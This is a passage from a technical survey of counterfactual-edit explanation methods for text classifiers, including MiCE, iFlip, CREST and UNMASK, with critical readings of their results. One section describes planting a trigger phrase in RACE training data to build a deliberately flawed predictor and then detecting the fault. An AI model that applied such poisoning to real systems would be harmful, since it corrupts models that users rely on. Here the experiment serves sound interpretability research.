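The *flip rate* is the share of texts for which MiCE found an edit that produced the contrast label. Ross and colleagues call the size of an edit *minimality*, and measure it as the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the original. *Fluency* is a ratio that compares how well a separate language model can guess each word in the edited text and in the original. A ratio of 1 means it guesses both equally well.

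The flip rate is the least informative column, because even an editor with no special training, using the same search, flipped 99.5% of the IMDB reviews. It had to change 36% of the words, so the training mainly makes the edits smaller. Most of the reduction comes from the labels. With gradient-based masking but no labels at either stage, the average edit was 36.9% of the review, and labels at only one stage brought it no lower than 32.7%. Random masking during the editor's training raised the average edit from 17.3% to 25.7% on IMDB and lowered the flip rate on RACE to 79.9%.

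Even the best figure, 17.3%, is "minimal" only in a loose sense. In a 230-word review, it amounts to about 40 words, which is a lot to read to explain one prediction. A fluency ratio near 1 also doesn't guarantee that the edited text makes sense. When MiCE edited a newsgroup post about a baseball stadium to change its predicted topic to "alt", it replaced one team name after another with "Atheists", producing a text in which the New York Football Atheists move to a new stadium. The editor evidently inserted a word associated with the label wherever it could.

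Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits with human edits on 76 IMDB reviews that people had edited to reverse the sentiment, keeping only those where the human edit also changed the predictor's output. The human edits were slightly smaller, changing 14.9% of the review against 17.9% for MiCE. On average, MiCE changed 29.8% of the original words that people changed. This is not far above chance, because changing about 18% of the words at random would change about 18% of the ones people chose.

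The low overlap does not count against MiCE as it would against a rationale model's precision, because people edited the reviews to change their correct labels, while MiCE edits them to change the classifier's output. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, overlap with human edits measures plausibility. An edit has a built-in check for faithfulness that a highlight lacks, since anyone can run the classifier on the edited text and see whether the label changes. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) similarly describes MiCE as partly grounded in the model's behaviour, because the model's prediction determines when the search stops.

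### A score of seven out of ten

One review in the IMDB experiment praises a wartime film at length for its characters, acting and comic moments, and ends with "7/10". MiCE changes only this rating, to "4/10", and the classifier's prediction switches from positive to negative, although the rest of the review is still praise.

To find out whether this was typical, Ross and colleagues examined the 902 reviews in which MiCE had changed at most 5% of the words. They compared how often MiCE removed or inserted each word with how often it occurs in reviews generally. In edits toward a negative label, the words removed most disproportionately were "10/10", "8/10", "7/10", "9" and "enjoyable". In edits toward a positive label, "4/10" ranked first among removals, and "10" was among the top five insertions, along with words such as "excellent". Ross and colleagues conclude that when a review contains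 a score, the classifier may ignore the rest of the text.

The wartime review supports that conclusion for one text. The word counts are weaker evidence because the selection of reviews favours the conclusion. A score is a strong cue that takes up one word, so reviews with scores are exactly the ones where a tiny edit can succeed. The counts do not show how the classifier treats the other four fifths of the reviews. It is also debatable whether a score is a misleading cue, since a reviewer who writes "7/10" is stating a verdict that a person would use too. But a person would not call a review negative because of "4/10" alone when every sentence praises the film.

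Edits can also help a developer understand individual errors. In one RACE passage, Mark takes his only flight in his friend's small plane and afterwards thanks the friend for "those two trips", meaning his first and his last. The model answers that Mark flew twice. MiCE changes this answer to "only once" by editing the thank-you to mention tricks instead of two trips. A developer could hypothesize that the model treated the joke as a literal statement, but would need to test this on more jokes.

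### A fault that no highlight could mark

Ross and colleagues' strongest evidence against highlights comes from an experiment with a deliberately flawed predictor. In about 10% of the RACE training passages, they inserted the phrase "It is interesting to note that" before a sentence containing the right answer, to teach the predictor to choose whichever answer was nearest to the phrase. The flawed predictor and a normal one both scored 84% on the test set, so accuracy did not reveal the flaw.

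MiCE then edited test passages for the faulty predictor, and 17.2% of its edits contained "interesting to note that". In one passage, a strict father's children all go to the same university, and the model predicts "All". The edit adds a sentence, beginning with the planted phrase, about three of the children getting good marks. The prediction changes to "Three", although all of the children still go to the university in the edited passage.

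A method that scores or selects words could not have exposed the fault here, because it can mark only words already in the passage, and the phrase was not there. An editor can add such a phrase and show its effect on the prediction, which helps developers looking for hidden faults.

However, the experiment lacks a comparison for the 17.2%. An editor learns from training passages, and if those included the altered ones, it may write the phrase regardless of how the predictor uses it. The same editor should therefore have been run on the normal predictor too. If the phrase appeared in nearly as many edits there, it would reflect the editor's training more than the predictor's fault. The example is also ambiguous, because the inserted sentence contains the word "three" as well as the phrase. Inserting the sentence without the phrase would have separated their effects.

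### What each kind of explanation can establish

Highlights leave the contrast case open in most rationale models, but not in all those on Ross and colleagues' list. Chang and colleagues' class-wise game selects text separately for every label, so a reader can see evidence for "on foot" as well as for "by train". In a task with only two labels, the contrast case is always clear, because the only alternative to "positive" is "negative". For film reviews, the argument therefore still applies only in that a highlight does not show what would have to change.

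Class-wise selections do not supply that either, because the generator can choose only words already in the text. For the train-station passage, a selection for "on foot" might be the remark that the town is small. It could not mention a meeting at Ann's home, because Linda did not write about one. Similarly, for the wartime film, no selection could contain "4/10".

A mask can express a contrastive edit that only deletes words, such as removing "not" from the pillow-case question. The comprehensiveness score of DeYoung and colleagues uses the same operation. Highlights can therefore contribute to contrastive explanation when the contrast depends on removing text, but not when it depends on adding or replacing text.

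Rationale models have the advantage that a hard mask keeps unselected words out of the predictor, whereas an edit doesn't show whether the classifier used the words left unchanged. Changing "7/10" to "4/10" was enough to change the prediction for this review, but the classifier might have needed both the original score and the praise to output "positive".

An edit is also only one of many ways to change the classifier's prediction. For each of the 76 reviews with human edits, a human edit and a MiCE edit both changed the same classifier's output, but they mostly changed different words. Either edit, shown alone, would look like the only reason for the prediction. *TIGTEC* (2023), which presents a later editing method, criticizes MiCE for not addressing diversity among edits.

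An edit may also contain more changes than it needs. Ross and colleagues describe a strict standard, under which an edit is minimal if no part of it would have been enough on its own, and acknowledge that their search does not guarantee this. Checking every subset of a long edit is infeasible, because 40 separate changes have about a trillion subsets. Undoing the changes one at a time takes only 40 runs of the classifier and would catch any change that is unnecessary by itself, but it can miss pairs of changes that can be undone together but not separately. The search can also produce larger edits than necessary because it samples its fillings at random, so a small mask may fail by chance and lead the search to try a larger one.

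MiCE works on any neural classifier that allows access to its gradients, and it does not change the classifier's accuracy. A rationale model has to replace the classifier and may predict less well. Edits are more useful for finding faults in a classifier that is already in use, but a rationale model with a hard mask is needed to show which words the predictor could not have used for each output.

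### Edits written by language models

MiCE needs a specially trained editor for every task. Large language models remove that step because they can rewrite text on request, but early methods that used them were much less reliable. McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, tested five editing methods on a BERT classifier. Older methods that substitute words using the classifier's internals were effective at changing the label. Methods based on large language models wrote more natural text but often left the label unchanged. A language model that receives only the text and the target label can make a review resemble a typical negative one, but it has no information about this particular classifier's decision boundary.

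*iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) goes back to using the classifier to guide the edits. A language model proposes an edit, and the classifier labels it. If the label is the intended one, the process stops. Otherwise the language model gets its failed attempt back with feedback and tries again, up to a fixed number of times. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence in its prediction, a list of the words that most influenced that prediction, or the language model's own critique of its edit.

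The figures below are the percentages of texts for which edits by Llama 3.3 70B changed a BERT classifier's label. FIZLE prompts the model for an edit once, without feedback. CGG also prompts it once, but the prompt identifies the words that matter most. For SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs described earlier, the model edits one sentence of each pair.

| Method | IMDB reviews | News topics | SNLI, first sentence | SNLI, second sentence |
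|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE | 92.4 | 41.6 | 40.2 | 53.4 |
| CGG | 88.7 | 52.6 | 30.7 | 27.1 |
| iFlip, confidence | 99.6 | 89.0 | 58.0 | 64.2 |
| iFlip, important words | 99.6 | 86.0 | 52.2 | 60.6 |
| iFlip, written criticism | 99.6 | 90.0 | 56.6 | 68.0 |

Retrying clearly helps, most of all on news topics, but the content of the feedback matters less than one might expect. In this table, the classifier's confidence, a single number, does slightly better as feedback than a list of important words. Much of the gain probably comes from having several attempts and a classifier to check them. Wang and colleagues do report that retrying with feedback works better than retrying without it. They also report that it is better to stop at the first success, since further rewriting can undo a working edit.

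The method with the higher flip rate also changes the text more. On news topics, the similarity in meaning between original and edited text, on a scale where 1 is identical, fell from 0.71 with FIZLE to 0.53 with written criticism. Readers can learn less about what decided the label when the text has changed that much. The measure of success is also looser than MiCE's because it counts any change of label. An edit meant to show why an article is "sports" and not "business" would count even if the classifier predicted "world".

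In a user study, three readers rated ten news articles and preferred iFlip to FIZLE and CGG for completeness, feasibility and overall satisfaction. The sample is too small for firm conclusions, and readers' preferences are judgements of plausibility whatever the sample size.

### Models that explain themselves

When the classifier is a large language model, it can write its own edit. A doctor might ask a model why it rates a patient with a blood pressure of 135 as high-risk, and the model might reply that it would have said "low risk" at 110. This removes the need to search for an edit, but the reply isn't guaranteed to be true. Researchers test it by giving the altered case to the same model in a new conversation.

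Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, ran this test on seven models and six datasets. In one of their word problems, a box starts with 2 pounds of jelly beans, and its weight triples, rises by 2 pounds, and then doubles to 16 pounds. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B to change the problem so that the answer became 25. The model raised the starting weight to 3 pounds, which gives 22. When it then solved the edited problem from scratch, it answered 26. A starting weight of 3.5 pounds would have worked. On problems of this kind, most of the models reached the target answer in fewer than 10% of cases.

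When the task was to predict people's income, the largest Llama model's edits reached the intended label 67% of the time if it judged them in a new conversation, but 99% of the time if it could still see the earlier request. A model that can see which answer it was supposed to produce tends to produce it, so checking an edit within the same conversation is nearly useless.

An edit should reach the target label and change as little as possible. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) also measured whether models' edits are as small as they could be. Nobody can measure this for free text, because nobody can list all possible edits. The researchers therefore described each case by two to four features with a limited number of values, and had the model classify every combination. The house-price data, for instance, has 1,600 possible houses. Once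 the model has labeled them all, the nearest house with the other label can be found by lookup.

Their main measure is *excess distance*:

$$\text{ED} = d(z, z') - d(z, z_M),$$

where $z$ is the original case, $z'$ the model's edit, $z_M$ the nearest case with the other label, and $d$ a distance that averages the changes in all features, each as a share of its range. Suppose a house has three bedrooms, two bathrooms, two floors and 4,000 square feet, and the model would call it expensive if it had 5,000. The nearest edit then has a distance of 0.03. If the model instead proposes the largest house in the data, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet, the distance is 0.62 and the excess 0.59.

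OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house in 46% of the cases where it had to make a house expensive. Such an explanation shows only that a very large house would cost more. The model's edits always changed its answer on all three datasets, but their average excess distance was 0.42 for houses and 0.50 for heart disease. Across the seven models, only 2.9% of edits were the smallest possible.

When Mayne and colleagues asked explicitly for the smallest change, the share of edits that changed the answer on the income data fell from 97% to 36%. The successful edits were now very small, but the rest misdescribed the model by implying that its answer would change when it did not. No model found the smallest edit in more than 32% of cases on any dataset.

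The reasoning models could compare distances almost perfectly, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain the failures. Random variation in answers doesn't explain them either, since 91% of one model's failed edits still failed under each of 50 rewordings of the question. In 30 records of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the researchers found no attempt to predict how the model itself would answer. It wrote about the decision boundary as if it belonged to another system. Telling it to predict its own answers raised the success rate only from 21% to 23%.

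In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on film reviews and sentence pairs. When simply asked for a minimal edit, the smallest Llama produced one that changed its own verdict on 3% of the film reviews, and the largest did so on 82%. Each doubling in model size was associated with a gain of about 12 percentage points. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues had written that smaller models tend to succeed more often, but in their own figures for the two decision-making tasks, the larger model did better in four of six pairs.

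These high rates are compatible with the finding on tabular data. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" reverses the sentiment of a review by a wide margin, so a model can make such an edit without locating its decision boundary. The edited texts stayed close to the originals, but measuring how much closer they could have been would require a list of all possible edits.

Kalyvas and colleagues also compare edits with human rationales by measuring what share of a model's changes fall inside passages that annotators had marked as evidence. This share rose with model size, to between 0.50 and 0.59 for the largest models on film reviews. It was also higher in most settings when the model first listed the words behind its verdict and then changed only those. The researchers conclude that such guidance makes edits look more human but also makes them less faithful. Their table supports only part of this.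 Guided edits changed the verdict more often than plain ones in 11 of 20 settings, and slightly more often on average (63% against 62%). Guidance did lower the rate on both tasks for the three largest Qwen models. The safer conclusion is that agreement with human evidence and success at changing the verdict can vary independently, so a good score on one does not imply a good score on the other.

All these tests used models from 2024 and early 2025, and larger or newer ones may do better. Still, when a model writes an edit to explain its own prediction, someone has to run the edited text through the model to confirm that the prediction changes. MiCE and iFlip include this check.

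### Edits that should leave the label alone

The edits described so far are meant to change the label. Others are meant to keep the true label while removing a cue that the classifier should not depend on. If the output still changes, the classifier was using the cue. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses this principle to search for such cues automatically.

Their main test case is MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs like SNLI. In its training data, the odds that a pair is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high if it contains the word "never". That is a fact about the data, and a classifier trained on it may or may not have picked it up. UNMASK finds out in several steps:

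1. A language model looks at unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a small piece of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. The program runs this code on the training data and keeps patterns that go with a label on one part of the data and again on another.
3. It checks whether the classifier over-predicts that label when the pattern is present but the true label is a different one.
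4. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing their meaning. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a model from another company, Qwen3-32B, judges whether the meaning survived. Rejected edits go back for another attempt.
5. The program compares the classifier's probability for the suspect label before and after.

If removing "never" lowers the probability of "contradiction" from 0.80 to 0.65 while the right answer stays the same, the edit caused the 15-percentage-point drop. A pattern counts as exploited only if the average drop exceeds 3 percentage points and is statistically significant.

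A BERT classifier exploited nine of the ten patterns found in MNLI, and a RoBERTa classifier exploited six. Earlier research had already identified several of them, such as a bias towards "entailment" when the two sentences share many words. One pattern combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. Its odds ratio was 10, far above that of "never" alone, yet neither classifier depended on it. A strong correlation in the data is therefore poor evidence that a model uses it.

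UNMASK found no exploited patterns in film reviews, either among the five it could test on SST-2, a set of single sentences, or among the eight on IMDB. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because the task is about words of praise and blame. However, an edit that removes "terrible" but must keep the review negative will tend to put in something like "awful", and a classifier that relies heavily on such words would hardly react. The test therefore shows only that no single word is indispensable as long as its meaning is still expressed elsewhere.

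It also doesn't contradict what Ross and colleagues found about scores. They studied a larger classifier, and changing "7/10" to "4/10" alters the evidence in the review, whereas UNMASK's edits are supposed to preserve it. An edit like UNMASK's would delete "7/10" and leave all the praise in place. If the classifier then became less confident, that would be better evidence that it over-relies on scores than a prediction that flips when the score is lowered.

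The method depends on edits that preserve the label, and in an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 did. A harder problem is that no edit removes only one thing. Taking "never" out of a sentence may also shorten it or change its rhythm, and when several suspect patterns occur in the same text, GPT-4o removes them together. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat the measured drop as an upper limit on what each pattern contributes. Because every pattern must be code that returns true or false, the search cannot find cues such as tone or topic, which no simple rule can capture.

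## Using selected words to make edits, and edits to train selection

MiCE needs a way to choose which words to rewrite, and rationale models are trained to pick out the words that matter. *CREST* (Treviso, Ross and colleagues, 2023) combines the two. A rationale model picks the words to blank out, and a language model refills the blanks to suit another label. The edited texts then help train a new rationale model. The team included researchers who had worked on MiCE and on SPECTRA, the rationale model that selects words without random sampling.

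### One review through the editor

CREST's *masker* is a SPECTRA model trained to classify film reviews, with a budget of 30% or 50% of the text. One negative review in the paper begins "If you haven't seen this, it's terrible. It is pure trash." and ends with the writer "still screwed up from it" 17 years later. The review has 25 words, so a 30% budget allows about eight. Judging by the result, the masker selected "terrible" and "pure trash" among them.

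The program blanks out the masked words and puts the label "positive" in front of the remaining text. The *editor*, a small T5 model trained like MiCE's, then fills the blanks. The edited review contains "worth seeing" and "very funny", but the writer is still "screwed up from it", because the editor can change only the masked words and the masker did not select that phrase.

CREST replaces MiCE's search with a single mask of a preset size, which takes much less computation but does not include a check that the edit changes a prediction. An optional filter can add this check afterwards by discarding edits that the masker's predictor does not assign to the new label.

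Edits to longer reviews can go badly wrong. One review praises Matthau as Einstein and a scene in which physicists play "badmitton". Its edited version contains "The acting is unhau" and "the physic nerves of Symitton". The leftover syllables suggest that the masker blanked out pieces of words, since T5 splits rare words into fragments.

### Validity, fluency and diversity

Treviso and colleagues measured four properties of the edits. *Validity* is the percentage of edits that a separate RoBERTa classifier assigns to the intended label. *Perplexity*, their measure of fluency, is lower when a language model can predict the text more easily. *Self-BLEU* measures how much the edited texts resemble one another, so a low score means high diversity. *Distance* is the amount of change relative to the text's length. PolyJuice, an older editor built on GPT-2, does not aim for a particular label.

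| Method | Reviews: validity | Perplexity | Self-BLEU | Distance | SNLI: validity | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human edits | 93.4 | 72.9 | 81.7 | 0.14 | 93.9 | 0.42 |
| PolyJuice | 36.7 | 68.6 | 56.4 | 0.45 | 41.8 | 0.40 |
| MiCE, with search | 72.1 | 76.7 | 73.8 | 0.20 | 76.2 | 0.35 |
| MiCE, 30% masked | 76.8 | 79.4 | 49.6 | 0.39 | 77.3 | 0.40 |
| MiCE, 50% masked | 83.2 | 89.9 | 20.7 | 0.65 | 84.5 | 0.52 |
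| CREST, 30% masked | 75.8 | 67.3 | 57.6 | 0.33 | 75.5 | 0.29 |
| CREST, 50% masked | 93.2 | 50.7 | 23.1 | 0.66 | 81.2 | 0.41 |

CREST's clearest advantage over MiCE is on film reviews with half the text masked, where its validity is 10 points higher at the same distance. But these edits change about two thirds of the review, so it is hard to tell from them which words decided the label. With 30% masked, the two methods are about equally valid, and CREST changes somewhat less of the text. On SNLI, the paper claims that CREST with 50% masked beats MiCE with 30% masked on every measure at a similar distance, but its table shows a lower, and therefore better, perplexity for MiCE (59.7 versus 62.6).

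MiCE's flip rates are lower here than in its original paper, partly because Treviso and colleagues turned off its label check and used a smaller editor. Perplexity is also a doubtful measure of quality. CREST's text scores 50.7 and genuine reviews score 66.5, which means CREST's text is more predictable than what people write.

In a small blind study, two people rated 50 examples from each dataset on a scale of 1 to 5. For film reviews, CREST's edits scored 4.06 for validity and 3.44 for naturalness, compared with 2.76 and 2.29 for MiCE's edits and 4.60 and 4.36 for human edits. On SNLI, CREST's edits matched the human ones. The raters saw only edits made with 50% of the text masked, whereas the training experiments used 30%.

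CREST did less well in an outside test, *CEval* (Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2024), which ran several editors on 488 film reviews and a BERT classifier. CREST changed the classifier's label in 71% of cases and MiCE in 100%. GPT-3.5 graded the writing from 1 to 5, giving CREST an average of 2.27 and MiCE 2.77. On SNLI, CREST changed the label in only 39% of cases, against 85% for MiCE. MiCE changed more labels because it could test its edits on the target classifier, which CREST never saw, but that does not explain CREST's lower marks for writing. CREST produced the most varied edits, but it changed nearly twice as many words as MiCE.

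### Making the two masks agree

In CREST's second half, a new SPECTRA model trains on pairs of original and edited texts. It selects words from each and predicts a label from each selection. With $y_f$ for the original label and $y_c$ for the new one, the loss is

$$L_f(y_f, \hat{y}) + \alpha L_c(y_c, \tilde{y}) + \lambda\left(\lVert z - z^* \rVert^2 + \lVert \tilde{z} - \tilde{z}^* \rVert^2\right).$$

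$L_f$ and $L_c$ are the prediction losses on the original and the edit, and $z$ and $\tilde{z}$ are the new model's masks for them. The target $z^*$ is the old masker's selection, and the target $\tilde{z}^*$ marks the words that the editor inserted or substituted. The last term, which Treviso and colleagues call agreement regularization, pulls each mask towards its own fixed target rather than comparing the two masks directly. The targets correspond because the editor made its changes where the masker had left blanks.

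Suppose the original is "A terrible film from 1998" and the edit is "A wonderful film from 1998". Both targets are 0 1 0 0 0. If a model selects "terrible" in the original but "1998" in the edit, it selects one unwanted word and misses "wonderful", so the term in brackets is 2.

The year might correlate with negative reviews in the training data by chance, and a model trained only on originals could learn to rely on it. In the pair, the same year appears with both labels, so a predictor that treats it as negative misclassifies the edited text, which raises $L_c$. The agreement term also penalises selecting the year in either text.

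The agreement term must have the most influence on selection, because $\alpha$ was only 0.01. Its weight, $\lambda$, was 0.001 for film reviews and 0.1 for SNLI. For film reviews, if the model selects 60 words from each of two 200-word texts and none of them matches the target, the penalty is 0.24, about a third of the loss from guessing between two labels.

The method trains the new model on the old masker's mistakes. If the masker wrongly blanks out "1998" and the editor writes "2005", the targets for both the original and the edited text include the year, so the new model is trained to repeat the error. If the editor restores "1998", only the original's target includes the year.

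### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar text

The next table gives accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over five runs. Crowd workers wrote the edits in the revised sets, and experts wrote those in contrast IMDB. Rotten Tomatoes, SST-2, Amazon and Yelp contain reviews from other sources. "Break" is a set of sentence pairs that differ by a simple word change.

| Test set | Originals only | Human edits added | CREST edits added | CREST edits with agreement |
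|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 91.1 ± 0.3 | 90.9 ± 0.5 | 90.8 ± 0.2 | 91.2 ± 0.5 |
| Revised IMDB | 91.4 ± 0.8 | 92.9 ± 0.9 | 91.6 ± 1.3 | 92.9 ± 0.5 |
| Contrast IMDB | 88.5 ± 0.9 | 90.4 ± 1.6 | 89.2 ± 0.4 | 89.7 ± 1.1 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 76.5 ± 1.6 | 76.6 ± 1.5 | 76.7 ± 1.0 | 77.3 ± 2.3 |
| SST-2 | 79.8 ± 1.6 | 80.7 ± 1.3 | 80.6 ± 0.6 | 81.1 ± 2.4 |
| Amazon | 86.0 ± 0.7 | 86.3 ± 1.0 | 86.4 ± 0.6 | 86.8 ± 0.8 |
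| Yelp | 88.5 ± 0.7 | 89.1 ± 1.2 | 89.1 ± 0.5 | 89.3 ± 0.7 |
| SNLI | 86.6 ± 0.2 | 86.6 ± 0.3 | 86.6 ± 0.3 | 86.6 ± 0.1 |
| Hard SNLI | 73.7 ± 0.2 | 74.9 ± 1.1 | 74.7 ± 1.1 | 75.5 ± 1.3 |
| Revised SNLI | 71.1 ± 0.8 | 72.4 ± 0.3 | 71.6 ± 0.8 | 67.0 ± 1.3 |
| Break | 69.5 ± 1.5 | 70.1 ± 1.9 | 71.2 ± 1.4 | 69.9 ± 1.7 |

For sentiment, agreement scores higher than training on originals alone in all seven rows, but only the 1.5-point gain on revised IMDB exceeds the variation between runs. On that set, the model matches one trained with human edits, without using any. The gains of 0.8 to 1.3 points on the four outside sources are within that variation.

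Training with agreement lowers accuracy on revised SNLI by about four points, the largest change in the table, and the paper's discussion does not mention it. Revised SNLI tests small edits that change the label, so training on such pairs ought to help there. The agreement term, which has a much larger weight on SNLI, is a likelier cause than the edits themselves, since adding the edits as ordinary training data did no harm.

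It is also unclear whether film reviews need the agreement term. When Treviso and colleagues added filtered edits equal to 4% of the IMDB training set, without the agreement term, accuracy reached 77.7% on Rotten Tomatoes, 80.8% on SST-2, 87.0% on Amazon and 89.8% on Yelp. Three of these four scores are higher than those obtained with the agreement term. Accuracy varied erratically with the amount added, though, and all four scores were lower at 8%.

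### Can someone predict the model from its rationale?

An explanation has high *simulability* if it helps an observer predict what the model does. *Forward simulability* is about predicting the output on the original text, and *counterfactual simulability* is about predicting it on a changed version. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), a model outputs that dolphins swim, with the explanation that "all aquatic animals swim". A reader would expect it to output that starfish swim too. If it does not, the explanation has misled the reader.

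CREST replaces the observer with automatic measures. For forward simulability, a simple linear model, the student, receives the rationale and has to output the classifier's label. The score is the percentage of texts on which it succeeds. For counterfactual simulability, the editor refills the words in the rationale, and the score is the percentage of texts on which the classifier's label changes:

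$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\,C(x_n) \ne C\left(G(x_n \odot z_n)\right)\right],$$

where $C$ is the classifier, $G$ the editor, and $x_n \odot z_n$ stands for the text with its rationale masked. Nobody predicts anything here, so this is really a flip rate.

The paper also reports plausibility as an AUC, the chance that a word human annotators marked scores higher than one they didn't mark.

| Measure | Originals only | CREST edits added | With agreement |
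|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility, film reviews | 0.673 ± 0.02 | 0.676 ± 0.01 | 0.690 ± 0.02 |
| Plausibility, SNLI | 0.774 ± 0.00 | 0.778 ± 0.00 | 0.781 ± 0.00 |
| Forward, film reviews | 91.7 ± 0.9 | 91.7 ± 0.6 | 91.9 ± 0.8 |
| Forward, SNLI | 59.3 ± 0.4 | 59.5 ± 0.1 | 59.3 ± 0.2 |
| Counterfactual, film reviews | 81.2 ± 2.8 | 84.5 ± 1.1 | 86.4 ± 1.6 |
| Counterfactual, SNLI | 70.0 ± 0.4 | 70.8 ± 0.5 | 70.7 ± 0.3 |

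The only large gain is the five-point rise in counterfactual simulability on film reviews. The gain in plausibility is smaller than one standard deviation on film reviews and consistent but tiny on SNLI, though Treviso and colleagues describe it as a large margin. Forward simulability barely changes, and it would not expose a degenerate model, because a student trained on the rationales could learn a code that uses commas to signal the label as easily as the predictor did.

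The five-point rise could also come from the training itself, because the model trained on edits of this kind, each with the opposite label, and so learned to change its output for them. An editor can often reverse a review whichever words it is allowed to change, so a comparison with randomly chosen masks would show how much the choice of words contributes.

Recent tests of language models' written explanations also use an observer, but add a baseline. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the observer guesses the model's answer to a changed question first without the explanation and then with it, so any improvement is due to the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a similar two-phase design with people and language models. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), before the models were trained to explain themselves, their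 explanations gave five observers no advantage over the baseline. After training, the explanations helped the weak observers but misled the strong ones, because the new explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. CREST's rationales have not been tested this way.

### When the selector picks the wrong sentence

*Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Plyler and Chi, 2025) shows how selection errors affect training on edits. Its method extends a 2021 system by Plyler, Green and Chi, not CREST. The selector picks one sentence from each review as the rationale. To edit a review, the program replaces that sentence with one selected from a review with the opposite label. It then trains a new selector on the original and edited reviews, and uses that selector to make better edits in the next round.

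Suppose a model that predicts sentiment about a beer's smell is given "This beer smells great. It tastes fantastic." and wrongly selects the second sentence. If that sentence is replaced with "It tastes terrible" and the review is labeled negative for smell, training on the edited review teaches the model to predict smell from remarks about taste. Replacing it with "It smells terrible" makes the review contradict itself but does less harm, because the negative label now comes with a negative remark about smell.

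In one of the paper's examples, the remark about smell agrees with the smell label in 90% of reviews, and the remark about taste agrees with it in 85%. By the paper's formula, if the selector errs 20% of the time, these figures become 82% and 57% in the combined dataset. The gap between the right and wrong sentence grows from 5 points to 25, so the next selector has an easier task. The calculation assumes that the inserted sentence is about the right aspect 80% of the time. If the selector's error rate reaches about 47% and wrong insertions rise to match, the gap no longer grows.

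For a simplified case with enough data, Plyler and Chi prove that repeated rounds reduce the error if it starts below a threshold. If it starts above the threshold, the rounds drive the selector towards the wrong aspect.

Their results, averaged over three runs, fit both outcomes. Precision on beer smell rose from 56.0% without edits to 77.8% after one round and 93.6% at the end. On hotel location, it rose from 71.0% to 84.7% and then 88.0%. On two other aspects, some runs evidently improved a great deal and others did not. Average precision on hotel cleanliness barely moved, from 55.8% to 56.0%, while the standard deviation grew from 2.7 to 17.1. On beer palate, the average rose from 23.1% to 37.6% and the standard deviation grew from 3.9 to 21.0.

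### Whether the edit deserves its new label

An edit used for training needs a correct new label, whereas an edit that explains a classifier only has to change the classifier's output. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 90 people label edits written by five language models and compared their answers with those of 15 automatic judges.

On film sentences edited with the FIZLE method, people found that only 42% to 67% of the edits had changed the label, while the judge models' figures were 15 to 43 points higher. On SNLI, people found that every edit had changed the label, while the judge models' figures were 14 to 44 points lower. (The paper describes the subtraction in the opposite order, but that would put some rates above 100%.) Automatic filters can therefore keep mislabelled edits on one task and discard good ones on another. Judges fine-tuned on the same dataset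 were among the least reliable, and CREST's filter is one of these.

Training on poor edits can make a classifier less accurate than training without edits. In *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals* (Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues, 2024), classifiers trained on a sample of SNLI reached 71.9% accuracy. Adding edits by crowd workers raised this to 76.7%, while adding edits by language models lowered it to between 48.7% and 63.5%, depending on the model.

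Newer pipelines do more to check their edits. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), the editor can mark an edit as infeasible. Claude Sonnet then judges each rewrite, Claude Opus tries once to correct any that fail, and the program discards those that fail again.

Little work from 2025 and 2026 builds on CREST. *FitCF* (2025) and *Gumbel Machine* (2026) cite it, and *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) mentions it in one sentence, alongside methods in which a language model does the editing. The guided prompts in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* follow the same order of steps, asking a model first to name the words behind its prediction and then to change them. This list differs from a mask because the model made its prediction from the whole text, so the unnamed words may have mattered as much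 as the named ones. The agreement term seems not to have been tested independently, and the evidence for it still comes from the 2023 paper.

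## What selection costs in accuracy, and what it buys

The predictor in a rationale model receives less text than an ordinary classifier, but the reader can see exactly which words the predictor could use. The effect on accuracy varies widely. On sentences from film reviews, HardKuma lost about 1.5 points of accuracy while keeping 40% of the words. Other selectors lost ten points or more, and in a few tests cutting text raised accuracy.

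### Charging for information

Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, state the exchange as an *information bottleneck*, a general principle for compressing data while keeping what bears on one chosen question. With $X$ for the text, $Z$ for the selection and $Y$ for the label, the aim is to minimise

$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;Y).$$

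The first term penalizes the selection for how much it reveals about the text. The second rewards it for how much it reveals about the label, and $\beta$ sets their relative weight. The maximum mutual information criterion contains only the second term, with a separate limit on length.

Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for real text, so Paranjape and colleagues train on an approximate bound. Their generator keeps or drops whole sentences. It gives sentence $j$ a probability $\theta_j$ of being kept, and the user sets a base rate $\pi$, such as 0.1. The loss is

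$$\mathbb{E}_{m}\left[-\log q(y \mid m \odot x)\right] + \beta \sum_j \left[\theta_j \log\frac{\theta_j}{\pi} + (1-\theta_j)\log\frac{1-\theta_j}{1-\pi}\right],$$

where $m$ is the mask and $q$ the predictor's probability for the right label. Here $\beta$ multiplies the cost, so a larger value favours compression, the opposite of its effect in the first formula. The expression in the last brackets is a divergence, which is zero when $\theta_j$ equals the base rate. With $\pi = 0.1$ and natural logarithms, one sentence costs:

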